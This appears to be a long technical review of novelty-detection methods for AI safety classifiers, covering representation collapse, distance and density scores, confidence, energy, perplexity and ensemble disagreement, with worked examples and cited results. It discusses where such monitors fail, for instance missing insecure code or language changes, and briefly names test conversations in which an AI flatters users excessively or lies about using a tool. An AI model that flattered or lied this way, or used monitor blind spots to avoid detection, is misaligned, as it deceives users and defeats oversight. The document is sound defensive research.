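The frozen embedding recognised images from other domains almost perfectly but was poor at noticing new classes. Yang and colleagues suggest that it lacks the fine distinctions within a narrow domain that training on labels provides. The classifier's layer was worse at recognising other domains, as their theorem predicts. But Mahalanobis distance on that layer reached 16.2%, far from the 95% that total collapse would imply, so much of the information about the domain had survived. No method did well on new classes within the domain, which are the image equivalent of near-OOD requests.

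These networks had started from pretrained weights, so pretraining didn't prevent the loss. Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2 on single domains. As training went on, its effective rank fell and it generally got worse at detecting other domains. Uppaal and colleagues saw a similar decline in RoBERTa while its accuracy on the familiar classes improved. They suggest stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise, but an operator who buys a finished classifier can't do that.

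An earlier layer may keep more information about the input, since later layers are closer to the label. In the toy case, an early layer might still contain both *h* and *t*, while the last layer keeps only *h*. Several layers can also be joined into one long list of numbers. Ray did this with an image network, combining an early layer of 128 numbers, meant to capture texture, with a late layer of 512, meant to capture content. The combined detector beat all the alternatives in Ray's comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.948 against 0.897 for a nearest-neighbour detector. Much of that lead could come from the component that was given examples of the novel inputs, so the result is weak evidence for joining layers. Joining layers also adds directions, and with them more of the irrelevant variation that Li and colleagues found harmful.

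The last two rows of the table use *two representations in sequence*, a method that Yang and colleagues call domain filtering. For each new image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the distance from the image to its 50th-nearest training image, using the frozen embedding.
2. If the distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of training images stay below, flag the image as novel and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute a novelty score from the classifier's own hidden layer.

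Filtering uses the frozen embedding to detect images from other domains and the classifier's layer to score the rest. Averaging the two scores would be simpler, but it would weaken the better score in both cases, because each representation is weak where the other is strong. With nearest-neighbour distance, filtering cut FPR@95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the result within the domain almost unchanged. The improvement also held for fairly close domains. One detector's FPR@95 for telling colon slides from chest X-rays fell from 41.0% to 0.4% with the filter.

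Filtering has two drawbacks. It flags about 1% of familiar inputs by design, regardless of how the classifier's layer would have scored them, and it depends on a clean reference set. Yang and colleagues left the rock photographs out of the averages above because the filter worked badly on them, with an FPR@95 of 52.5%. The training set contained oddities such as a picture of a marble countertop, and a threshold loose enough to accept them also let many novel images through. When Yang and colleagues lowered the share of training images that had to pass from 99% to 98%, FPR@95 fell to 27.9%. Logs of real requests are likely to contain many similar oddities, so an operator should inspect the most distant reference examples before setting this threshold.

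An operator who trains the classifier can also prevent some of the loss of information. Yang and colleagues (2026) add a second task to the training. They use a frozen DINOv2 model to compute a representation of each training image, then remove from it the directions that separate the classes. The network being trained has to predict what remains as well as the label, so training rewards it for keeping information that the labels don't require. The frozen model isn't used after training, so the method adds no computation per request.

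On a standard image network, the extra task lowered FPR@95 for Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9% on other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% on new classes. When the network in training was itself a DINOv2 model, FPR@95 on other domains fell only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues think this model gained little from the frozen copy because the two started out the same. Even 13.9% is far above the 1.1% that the frozen model achieved on other domains by itself.

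### Evidence from a safety classifier

All of this suggests using a pretrained model's representation for unfamiliar kinds of request, perhaps with the classifier's own layer as a second stage, but the most direct test on a safety classifier suggests the opposite. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma 2 9B into a safety classifier, then computed Mahalanobis distances using activations from either the original model or the classifier. They added each distance to the classifier's score and measured recall on kinds of harmful conversation missing from training, at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

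A language model produces a separate set of activations for every token, or word piece, so Feng and colleagues also had to choose how to turn these into one list. Average recall was as follows, compared with 38.8% for the classifier without any novelty score:

| Activations used | Original model | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Largest value over all tokens | 40.0% | 40.6% |
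| Last token only | 39.4% | 44.8% |

The classifier's activations clearly performed best only at the last token. Feng and colleagues point out that the classifier makes its decision from that token, so training shapes it most. In a model of this type, the last token is also the only one that can draw on the entire conversation. The domain feature collapse account predicts that novelty should be hardest to detect where the labels have the most influence, but in this case detection worked best there.

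Their other finding about activations looks more like collapse. Feng and colleagues plotted the two main directions of variation in a different safety classifier, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, much as neural collapse predicts for two labels. Several kinds of novel conversation fell on or near the same line, including ones in which the AI flatters the user excessively. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had collapsed distinctions its training didn't require. The plot can't establish that, because it leaves out the directions with little variation, to which Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight.

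Several differences between the studies could explain why the classifier's activations did better, and the most convincing is the kind of novelty tested. Three of the seven harmful test sets pair familiar kinds of user message with new kinds of bad response, which resembles new classes within a domain more than a change of domain. The frozen representations also did badly on new classes in the image and RoBERTa experiments, so the results of the three studies are consistent in this respect.

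Feng and colleagues also counted only harmful novel inputs as targets, whereas the image studies counted all novel inputs. They measured novelty as distance from safe conversations alone, so anything towards the unsafe end of the line got a high score. The detector may therefore have worked partly as a second harm classifier, which benefits from a representation shaped by safety labels.

Feng and colleagues offer some evidence against that reading. They report that adding the distance helped most on the kinds of conversation furthest from the line, which suggests that it detected something other than harm. But they measured improvement relative to the classifier's recall alone, which was almost zero for these conversations. Recall rose from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code, which lay far from the line, and from 55.7% to 62.2% on excessive flattery, which lay along it. Flattery gained more in percentage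 points, so the results don't settle what the distance was detecting.

The comparison may also have put the original model at a disadvantage. A language model learns to predict the next token, so its activations at the last token mostly serve that prediction and don't necessarily summarise the conversation. Embedding models learn to give similar texts similar vectors, so Gemma's weak result is little evidence of how a dedicated embedding model would have done.

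None of these differences explains the Swahili result. Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but the classifier combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The training conversations were in English, so language was constant and unrelated to the label, like *t* in the toy case. A fully collapsed representation would have placed the Swahili conversations among the English ones.

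The weight *b* in the toy case suggests a reason. Training on English alone does not directly strengthen or weaken a model's sensitivity to Swahili, so whatever the model learned in pretraining may persist unless weight decay or long training reduces it. Yang and colleagues trained their image networks for 75 to 500 passes through the data, while developers usually fine-tune large language models for only a few. If training length is the explanation, a lightly fine-tuned safety classifier would keep much of its general knowledge, and a small classifier trained for a long time on the same labels would keep less. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in data, model size and type of input.

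It is also unclear why a representation that registers a change of language so strongly registers insecure code so weakly. The oracle that Li and colleagues used on images, a linear classifier trained on the activations, could help explain this. If it can separate insecure code from familiar conversations, the information is present and the distance score fails to use it. If it can't, the representation probably lacks the information. An operator can run the same check on any candidate representation by holding back one kind of request from the reference set, but a good result applies only to that kind of request.

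## Measure distance and density

A novelty score can miss an unfamiliar request even when the representation preserves what makes it unfamiliar. In the RoBERTa experiment, changing only the scoring formula made new categories of news much easier to detect. The common scores either measure how far a request is from the reference set or estimate how dense the reference set is around it.

In the formulas below, x is a list of d numbers that represents a new request, and the reference set contains N such lists.

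### Distance to one centre

The simplest procedure averages the reference set into a centre μ and measures the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from each new request to it:

distance(x, μ) = √((x₁ − μ₁)² + … + (x_d − μ_d)²)

Cosine distance treats each list as an arrow from the origin and compares only the directions of the arrows. The formula is 1 − (x·μ)/(‖x‖‖μ‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of the arrow x. The result is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. Developers often normalise representations by dividing each one by its length. The squared Euclidean distance between two normalised representations is twice their cosine distance, so the two formulas rank requests identically.

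Both formulas treat every direction alike, which is a problem when the reference set varies more in some directions than in others. Suppose that the mean is (0, 0) and that the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, is 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by the standard deviation in its direction:

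| Point | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3/2 = 1.5 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5/0.5 = 3 |

The ranking reverses. If the reference set follows a bell curve in each direction, about 13% of familiar requests deviate by at least 1.5 standard deviations in the first direction, but only 0.3% deviate by at least 3 in the second.

The general formula also allows for numbers that rise and fall together:

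D(x)² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table of each number's variance and how much each pair of numbers varies together. Using this formula means modelling the reference set as a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud that may be stretched or tilted but has only one peak.

### Reference sets with several clusters

A safety classifier's training data usually form more than one cluster, so distance from a single centre can be misleading, as it was for the request halfway between the safe and unsafe clusters in the earlier example. Fitting a single Gaussian doesn't fix this, because the halfway request still has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while the eight training requests have distances of 1.3 to 1.5.

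*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the version of Mahalanobis distance that most researchers now use for classifiers. It gives each class its own mean:

1. Average the examples of each class *c* to get its mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every example the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all these deviations.
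3. For a new request, compute the Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

In the example, the variance within a class is 0.25 in both directions. The halfway request is therefore 3/0.5 = 6 standard deviations from the nearer mean, while every training request is at 1.41. This version needs labels or a clustering step, and it assumes that all classes have the same shape. When that assumption fails, false alarms concentrate in the widest classes, so an operator can check for this by counting false alarms by topic.

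*Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour* requires no assumption about shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, normalise all representations, compute the distance from a new request to every reference example, sort the distances and take the k-th smallest:

r_k(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1 and without normalising, the halfway request is 2.55 from its nearest neighbour, while each training request is 1 from its own. A larger k protects against a single odd reference example, but k has to stay below the number of examples in the smallest topic. Each training request here shares its cluster with only three others, so with k = 4 its fourth neighbour is in the other cluster, at least 5 away. The halfway request is still only 2.55 from its fourth neighbour, so it looks familiar again.

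Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for a dataset with ten classes of images and k = 200 for one with a hundred. A value of 200 would be a poor choice for a topic like suicide and self-harm, which had roughly 67 prompts in Llama Guard's training data.

Topics can also differ in density. Questions about resetting a password might all lie about 0.1 from their neighbours, while requests for short stories lie about 1 apart. A threshold loose enough for the stories would pass almost anything near the password questions. The *local outlier factor* (LOF), which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares the density around a request with the density around its neighbours:

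- reach(x, y) = the larger of distance(x, y) and r_k(y)
- density(x) = 1 / (average of reach(x, y) over the k nearest neighbours y of x)
- LOF(x) = (average density of those neighbours) / density(x)

Suppose a new request is 0.5 from its neighbours among the password questions. Its density is 1/0.5 = 2 and theirs is 1/0.1 = 10, so its LOF is 10/2 = 5. A request 0.5 from its neighbours among the stories has a reach of 1, the larger of 0.5 and 1, so its density equals theirs and its LOF is 1.

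LOF works poorly when there are duplicates, which are common in logs because users copy prompts from one another. If a log contains more than k copies of a prompt, LOF calculates their density as infinite and can give a slightly reworded version an infinite score. LOF values also have no fixed meaning, since a score of 1.1 may be unusual in one dataset while 2 is ordinary in another.

A *Gaussian mixture* describes the reference set as several clouds, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and weight π:

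p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_C N(x; μ_C, Σ_C)

N is the Gaussian density, and the novelty score is −log p(x). The fitting procedure finds the clouds without labels, but someone has to choose how many there are. The main danger is that a cloud shrinks onto a few examples and gives them very high density. The examples used for fitting then get much lower novelty scores than held-out examples of the same kind.

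A *one-class support vector machine*, a method Schölkopf and colleagues proposed in 1999, draws a boundary around the reference set. It measures similarity with a kernel, usually K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical requests and close to 0 for distant ones. Training selects some reference examples, the support vectors, and gives them weights α_i and an offset ρ. The novelty score is then:

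ρ − (α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + …)

A second setting, ν, limits the share of reference examples that can fall outside the boundary. The result depends heavily on γ. If γ is too large, new requests have a similarity of almost 0 to every reference example, so nearly all of them get the same score, ρ. If γ is too small, the boundary encloses one broad region, including the gaps between clusters.

### What changes in hundreds of dimensions

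In high dimensions, almost no familiar requests lie near the mean, although two-dimensional examples suggest that most do. If requests vary along 1,000 independent directions, each with variance 1, the squared distance of a request from the mean is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1 each. It therefore averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. This puts about 95% of familiar requests in a thin shell between 30.2 and 33.0 from the mean.

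This is also why high density doesn't make a request typical. The density of a Gaussian depends only on Mahalanobis distance:

log p(x) = −½D(x)² + constant

Density is therefore highest at the mean, about e^500 times as high as in the shell. But the probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and the shell has so much more volume that it contains practically all familiar requests. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but seeing that sequence would suggest that the coin lands heads more often than that.

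A request near the mean would thus be very unusual, but a score that flags only large distances would miss it. Nearest-neighbour distance would miss it too, because the mean is only about 32 from every request in the shell, while two requests in the shell are typically about 45 apart and even the nearest of 100,000 would be about 40 away. One remedy is to score |D(x)² − m|, where *m* is the average squared distance of held-out familiar requests. This flags requests that are too close to the mean as well as those that are too far from it.

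*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) proves that if representations follow a Gaussian, their lengths should concentrate around one value, then shows that the lengths vary much more than this in several image networks. In one of these networks, images with short representations got low Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black images tend to produce short representations, so detectors missed inputs that should have been easy to detect. Depending on the network, Mahalanobis distance passed more than 10% of the images as familiar in 5 to 14 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images. Normalising the representations reduced the number of failed tests to zero.

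An operator can check for this problem by plotting novelty scores against representation length. A strong correlation suggests that the score partly measures length. Normalising the representations takes almost no compute.

**Estimating the covariance.** With 1,000 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance can't be calculated without one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that Gaussian mixtures make this worse because every component needs its own matrix, whereas a single matrix shared by all the classes can be estimated from all their examples.

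Having somewhat more examples than dimensions isn't enough either. For Gaussian data with 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 examples, held-out familiar requests get squared distances about twice as large as those of the examples used for fitting. With 10,000 examples, they are about 11% larger. Comparing the two groups' distances is therefore a simple test of whether the reference set is large enough.

Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable by blending the measured covariance Σ̂ with a matrix that gives every direction the same variance. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, uses the common Ledoit–Wolf version:

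Σ = (1 − α)Σ̂ + α(tr(Σ̂)/d)I

Here tr(Σ̂)/d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and the method estimates α from the reference set. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the average is 2.125. With α = 0.1, the variances become 3.81 and 0.44, so the distance of (3, 0) rises slightly from 1.5 to 1.54 and that of (0, 1.5) falls from 3 to 2.27. With α = 1, the ranking is the same as for Euclidean distance. Shrinkage therefore makes the distance somewhat less sensitive to directions in which the reference set barely varies, as does the small constant that developers add to each variance.

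**Uninformative directions.** Suppose a novel request differs from familiar ones by 5 standard deviations in one direction and is ordinary in the other 999. A detector that measured only that direction would catch it easily. But the difference adds only 25 to the squared distance over all 1,000 directions, which has a standard deviation of about 45 among familiar requests, so AUROC falls to about 0.65.

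Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in an image network. Novel images stood out in the 120 directions with the most variation, but not in the rest, which still made up much of the total distance. Their fix, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance D₀, computed from one Gaussian fitted to the whole reference set without labels:

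RMD(x) = the smallest value over all classes *c* of D_c(x)² − D₀(x)²

If the classes don't differ in some direction, the two terms for that direction are nearly equal and cancel. In a simulation where only one direction was informative, relative Mahalanobis distance raised AUROC from 0.831 to 1.000. It raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 on a version of the CLINC150 test of out-of-scope queries, using representations from BERT before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.979 and the relative version 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed the uninformative features.

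The subtraction has a drawback. The table illustrates it by comparing the eight training requests with the halfway request and with the request at (1.5, 6.5), which is full of unfamiliar jargon. A higher score means a more novel request.

| Score | Training requests | Halfway request | Jargon request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian | 1.3 to 1.5 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | 1.4 | 6 | 10 |
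| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.3 to 0.3 | 36 | −1.0 |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance ranks the jargon request as more familiar than any training request. The two classes use equally little jargon, so the formula cancels the direction in which this request is extreme. The method could miss a change of language for the same reason if every reference request is in English. If the reference set has only one class, the two Gaussians are identical, so every request scores 0.

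Another approach is to discard some directions of variation before measuring distance or density. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that keeping only the main directions broadly improved detectors on one family of image networks, while a version with separate directions for each class worked better on another family. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), on detecting off-topic queries to a document search system, reports a good balance of accuracy and efficiency with 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than its baselines. But Li and colleagues found that directions that suit one kind of novelty can be wrong for another.

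### Storage and cost

The table assumes 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 reference examples and ten classes or mixture components. It also assumes that 5% of examples become support vectors.

| Score | Stored | Numbers stored | Multiplications per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean or cosine, one centre | Mean | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Mahalanobis, one Gaussian | Mean, covariance | 1 million | 1 million |
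| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | Ten means, one covariance | 1 million | 1 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Eleven means, two covariances | 2 million | 2 million |
| k-th nearest neighbour | All examples | 100 million | 100 million |
| Local outlier factor | All examples and their densities | 100 million | 100 million |
| Gaussian mixture | Ten means and covariances | 10 million | 10 million |
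| One-class support vector machine | Support vectors and weights | 5 million | 5 million |

An exact nearest-neighbour search through 100,000 stored examples needs few computing resources. An 8-billion-parameter safety classifier performs about 8 billion multiplications for every token it reads, roughly 80 times as many as the search. The examples take up 400 megabytes at 4 bytes per number. *ReMaD* (2026) rules out nearest neighbours for its purposes partly because comparing each input with individual examples can take a lot of computing resources when the dataset is large. For much larger sets, Sun and colleagues point to approximate search methods that take milliseconds even with billions of images.

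If the reference set comes from logs, storing the examples also means keeping representations of real users' requests, which an operator may want to avoid for privacy reasons. Means and covariances reveal much less about any single request.

### How the scores rank

The ranking of nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance on images has reversed since 2022, mainly because of normalising. Sun and colleagues set each method's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of novel images that also passed, so lower is better. On a network trained on ten classes, the share averaged 29.2% for nearest neighbours and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Across five novel datasets, it ranged from 18.5% to 47.8% for nearest neighbours and from 6.0% to 83.5% for Mahalanobis distance.

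But Sun and colleagues normalised the representations only for nearest neighbours. Müller and Hein did it for both and used the same measure on 44 image networks:

| Score | Novel images passed, average |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, normalised | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class, normalised | 34.9% |

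Normalising improved plain Mahalanobis distance on all but three of the networks. On one network, it cut the pass rate for novel images from 95.5%, which is no better than guessing, to 44.5%. Müller and Hein attribute at least two of the exceptions to representations whose lengths were already well behaved.

Mahalanobis distance remains weaker on near-OOD inputs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance matrix raised average AUROC on difficult image datasets from 0.688 to 0.798.

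Results on text give less reason to prefer one score over another. Balachandran removed one class of scanned documents at a time from a model's training data and treated it as novel. Across four such classes, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours differed by at most 0.013 in AUROC. In a similar test on newsgroup posts, all the scores that learned only from familiar examples did poorly on posts about Mac hardware, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the novel posts reached 0.88, so better use of the available information might have improved detection, although the classifier used different features.

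*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared detectors on 12 text datasets, using 33 representations from general language and embedding models. It didn't test Mahalanobis distance. The middle column gives AUROC averaged over all representations. The last column gives AUROC with the best representation for each dataset, which an operator couldn't identify in advance without novel examples.

| Score | Average representation | Best representation |
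|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| Local outlier factor (30 neighbours) | 0.783 | 0.882 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.747 | 0.897 |

The choice of representation made more difference than the choice of score. The best score also varied with the reference set. With the average representation, LOF did best of the three on all six datasets that treated one subject as familiar and others as novel, such as psychology abstracts against abstracts from other sciences. Nearest neighbours did best when the familiar texts covered 19 newsgroup topics. But the two methods used different numbers of neighbours, which could explain some of the difference.

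Harmful text isn't necessarily far from harmless text, whichever score an operator uses. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors with eight embedding models and found nearest-neighbour methods the most robust at default settings. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.96 on spam emails, but results on hate speech and offensive language rarely exceeded 0.6. In the embeddings, spam formed compact clusters, while offensive posts were scattered among ordinary ones, and no distance score can separate texts that lie in the same place. The detectors also learned from data that still contained the rare harmful texts, which may have made the task harder.

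### Which score to try first

The arithmetic on held-out distances suggests calling a reference set small if it has fewer than about ten examples per dimension. With 1,000 dimensions, that means fewer than 10,000 examples. These starting points are a judgement from the evidence above, since none of these comparisons used requests to a safety classifier:

| Reference set | First score to try | What to check |
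|---|---|---|
| Small, single topic | Nearest neighbours, with k between 1 and 5 | Whether a few odd examples make strange requests look familiar |
| Small, many topics | Nearest neighbours, with k below the size of the smallest topic | Whether false alarms come mostly from rare topics |
| Large, single topic | Mahalanobis distance with one Gaussian; LOF as an alternative | Whether the topic contains hidden clusters or many duplicates |
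| Large, many topics | Mahalanobis distance with one mean per topic | Whether false alarms come mostly from the widest topics |

Normalising the representations first makes sense in each case, as does using shrinkage with any Mahalanobis distance. For a small, single-topic set, cosine distance to the centre is a useful baseline. The nearest-neighbour method needs more storage, so it is only worth using if it outperforms that baseline.

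The last row of the table does not apply to frozen embeddings. Plain Mahalanobis distance did badly on frozen language models in both the BERT and RoBERTa experiments, so nearest neighbours or relative Mahalanobis distance is a better place to start. An operator who chooses the relative version should also compute nearest-neighbour distance, which can catch novelty that the subtraction cancels, such as a new language.

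## Use confidence, text likelihood or disagreement instead

Distance scores need a reference set and a representation that preserves what makes a request new. Other scores use a model's output instead: the classifier's confidence, the likelihood a language model assigns to the text, agreement among several classifiers, or a language model's stated certainty. These are often easier to compute, but most measure uncertainty about whether a request is harmful rather than how new it is.

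### Confidence

The formula that turns a classifier's scores for "unsafe" and "safe" into probabilities is the softmax function, and the scores are called logits. With K labels, it becomes:

p(label i) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, is the classifier's confidence. A detector can treat low confidence as a sign of novelty.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made confidence the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The confidence of a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive distinguished product reviews from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC was only 0.75 for detecting newsgroup posts about five unseen subjects. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading the probability literally, because their handwritten-digit classifier was on average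 91% confident about images of random noise. It was usually more confident about real digits, so AUROC was still 0.90.

Confidence carries less information in a safety classifier with only two labels, because it depends only on the gap between the two logits. Entropy, another common measure of doubt, depends on the same gap, so it ranks requests in the same order. A newer score from *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) subtracts the average of the other logits from the largest one. With two labels there is only one other logit, so this score equals the gap and gives the same ranking.

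### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also depends on how large the logits are:

E = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Higher energy is meant to indicate novelty. Two requests can have the same confidence but different energies:

| Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | −4.02 |
| (8, 4) | 0.98 | −8.02 |

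Adding 4 to both logits lowers energy by 4, so energy ranks the first request as more novel. Confidence does not change, because its logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit, and the largest logit rises by 4. This sum is about −0.02 in both rows.

In Liu and colleagues' main test, using energy instead of softmax reduced the share of novel images that passed as familiar from 51.0% to 33.0%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average, and fell on two of the six novel datasets. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) also found that energy separated unfamiliar requests to an assistant from familiar ones better than softmax, using the same classifier.

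Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, but the usual training loss doesn't guarantee this. The loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding 4 to both logits of a training request would change its energy but not the loss. Familiar requests may still tend to have low energy.

If a classifier has a single output *u* for "unsafe", energy gives no information about novelty beyond what *u* already provides. A single output is equivalent to fixing the "safe" logit at 0, which makes the energy −log(1 + e^u). This always falls as *u* rises, so energy only ranks requests by how harmful they look.

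### Doubt about the label and doubt about the request

Li and colleagues object that all these scores confuse two kinds of doubt. A classifier may be unsure which label applies to a familiar request, or it may confidently apply a label to a request unlike anything it learned from. These two requests, with invented probabilities, show the difference:

| Request | Compared with training data | p(unsafe) | Result of flagging low confidence |
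|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I open a locked door without the key?" | Familiar | 0.55 | Flagged |
| Fake café reviews | Novel | 0.01 | Passed |

The door request is ambiguous because the user could be locked out or breaking in. More training examples wouldn't show which is true, so the classifier's low confidence is appropriate. The café request contains none of the signs of harm that the classifier learned, so the classifier confidently labels it safe.

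Li and colleagues demonstrate both errors on images. Familiar photographs that showed objects from several classes received high uncertainty scores, which separated them from novel photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In another experiment, they trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

They found the same problem in text, using a language model that classifies how two sentences are related. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted 95.6% of pairs based on image captions and 82.6% of pairs based on Wikipedia questions. An energy threshold set the same way accepted 95.0% and 88.3%, so it didn't solve the problem. The caption result is less damaging because those pairs use the same three labels as the training data. If the model labelled them correctly, there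 was little reason to flag them.

Errors in the training labels can increase the overlap. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when a classifier gets familiar inputs wrong with low confidence, their scores are similar to those of novel inputs. Safety classifiers may be prone to this because people often disagree about what counts as harmful.

The main defence of confidence is that it works better than this argument suggests. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) report in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that it reaches AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99 on image benchmarks, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. Part of their explanation is that networks learn to extract features that distinguish the training classes. A novel image contains few of these features, so it tends to produce weaker activations and logits that are closer together.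 For example, a familiar input with logits (4, −4) has a confidence of 0.9997. A novel input that produces the same pattern at a quarter of the strength has logits of about (1, −1) and a confidence of 0.88.

Pearce and colleagues, writing before Li and colleagues, studied images whose correct labels were mostly clear, so their results don't cover ambiguous requests like the one about the door. They found that confidence failed mainly because familiar and novel images overlapped in the last layer. A distance score computed from that layer would have trouble telling the same images apart.

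Their explanation may not apply to safety classifiers. It depends on each label having distinctive features, but "safe" can act as a default for anything without signs of harm. A novel request with no such signs would then get a confident "safe" label. The attack detectors that Biswas tested behaved this way.

Another reply is that flagging an ambiguous request may be useful. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that the best score depends on the decision it supports:

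- To detect novelty, the best score is p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar), which doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right.
- To decide when a classifier should abstain, the best score is its expected error, which includes errors caused by ambiguity.

In a comparison of 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, some methods ranked near the top for one task and near the bottom for another. An operator who wants human reviewers to see likely mistakes should welcome a flag on the door request. But this argument doesn't help with the café request, where the classifier is wrong and confident.

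Faulty tests can also make detectors look worse than they are. Balachandran found a benchmark that counted a class from the training data as novel, and correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Balachandran presents this as a separate problem that adds to Li and colleagues' criticism rather than rebutting it.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model assigns each token a probability *p* given the tokens before it, and the token's loss is −log *p*, measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token.

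Perplexity can miss a short anomaly in a long request because it depends on the average negative log-likelihood per token. If every token in a 100-token request has a negative log-likelihood of 2 nats, the perplexity is e² ≈ 7.4. If five of the tokens are strange and have 8 nats each, the total is 95 × 2 + 5 × 8 = 230 nats, the average is 2.3 and the perplexity is about 10. In a 20-token request, the same five tokens would raise the perplexity to about 33.

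Feng and colleagues saw this dilution in real conversations. Excessive flattery made many tokens hard to predict, so perplexity detected it fairly well. When an AI lied about using a software tool, only a few tokens were unusual, so they had little effect on the average.

One remedy is to score the least likely stretch of text instead of the whole request. In the example, the least likely five-token stretch has a perplexity of about 3,000. But a rare surname or an order number can produce an equally high perplexity in a familiar request, and longer requests are more likely to contain one. Operators who use this remedy should check whether false alarms rise with length.

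Which conversations count as familiar depends on the language model. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on safe conversations, so perplexity measured how much a conversation differed from those. With a general language model, perplexity would measure how unusual the text is compared with that model's much broader training data.

A perfect model of familiar text may not be the best detector of novel text. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number *x* that follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on 2 for novel ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives a novelty score that rises with distance from 0, with an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives a score that rises with *x*, with an AUROC of 0.921. The wrong model does better because the novel inputs happen to have higher values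 of *x*, which can't be learned from familiar data alone.

Hard-to-predict text is therefore only indirect evidence that a request is novel. The café request is in plain English and may be easy to predict, while a familiar request to correct a misspelled address may be hard to predict.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that all judge the same request. Their disagreement can separate ambiguity from ignorance. The calculation takes the entropy of the members' average prediction, which measures total doubt, and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy here is in bits, and 1 bit is the maximum for two labels. With four members, three cases might look like this:

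| Case | p(unsafe) from each member | Total doubt | Average individual doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Novel, members differ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Novel, members share an error | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

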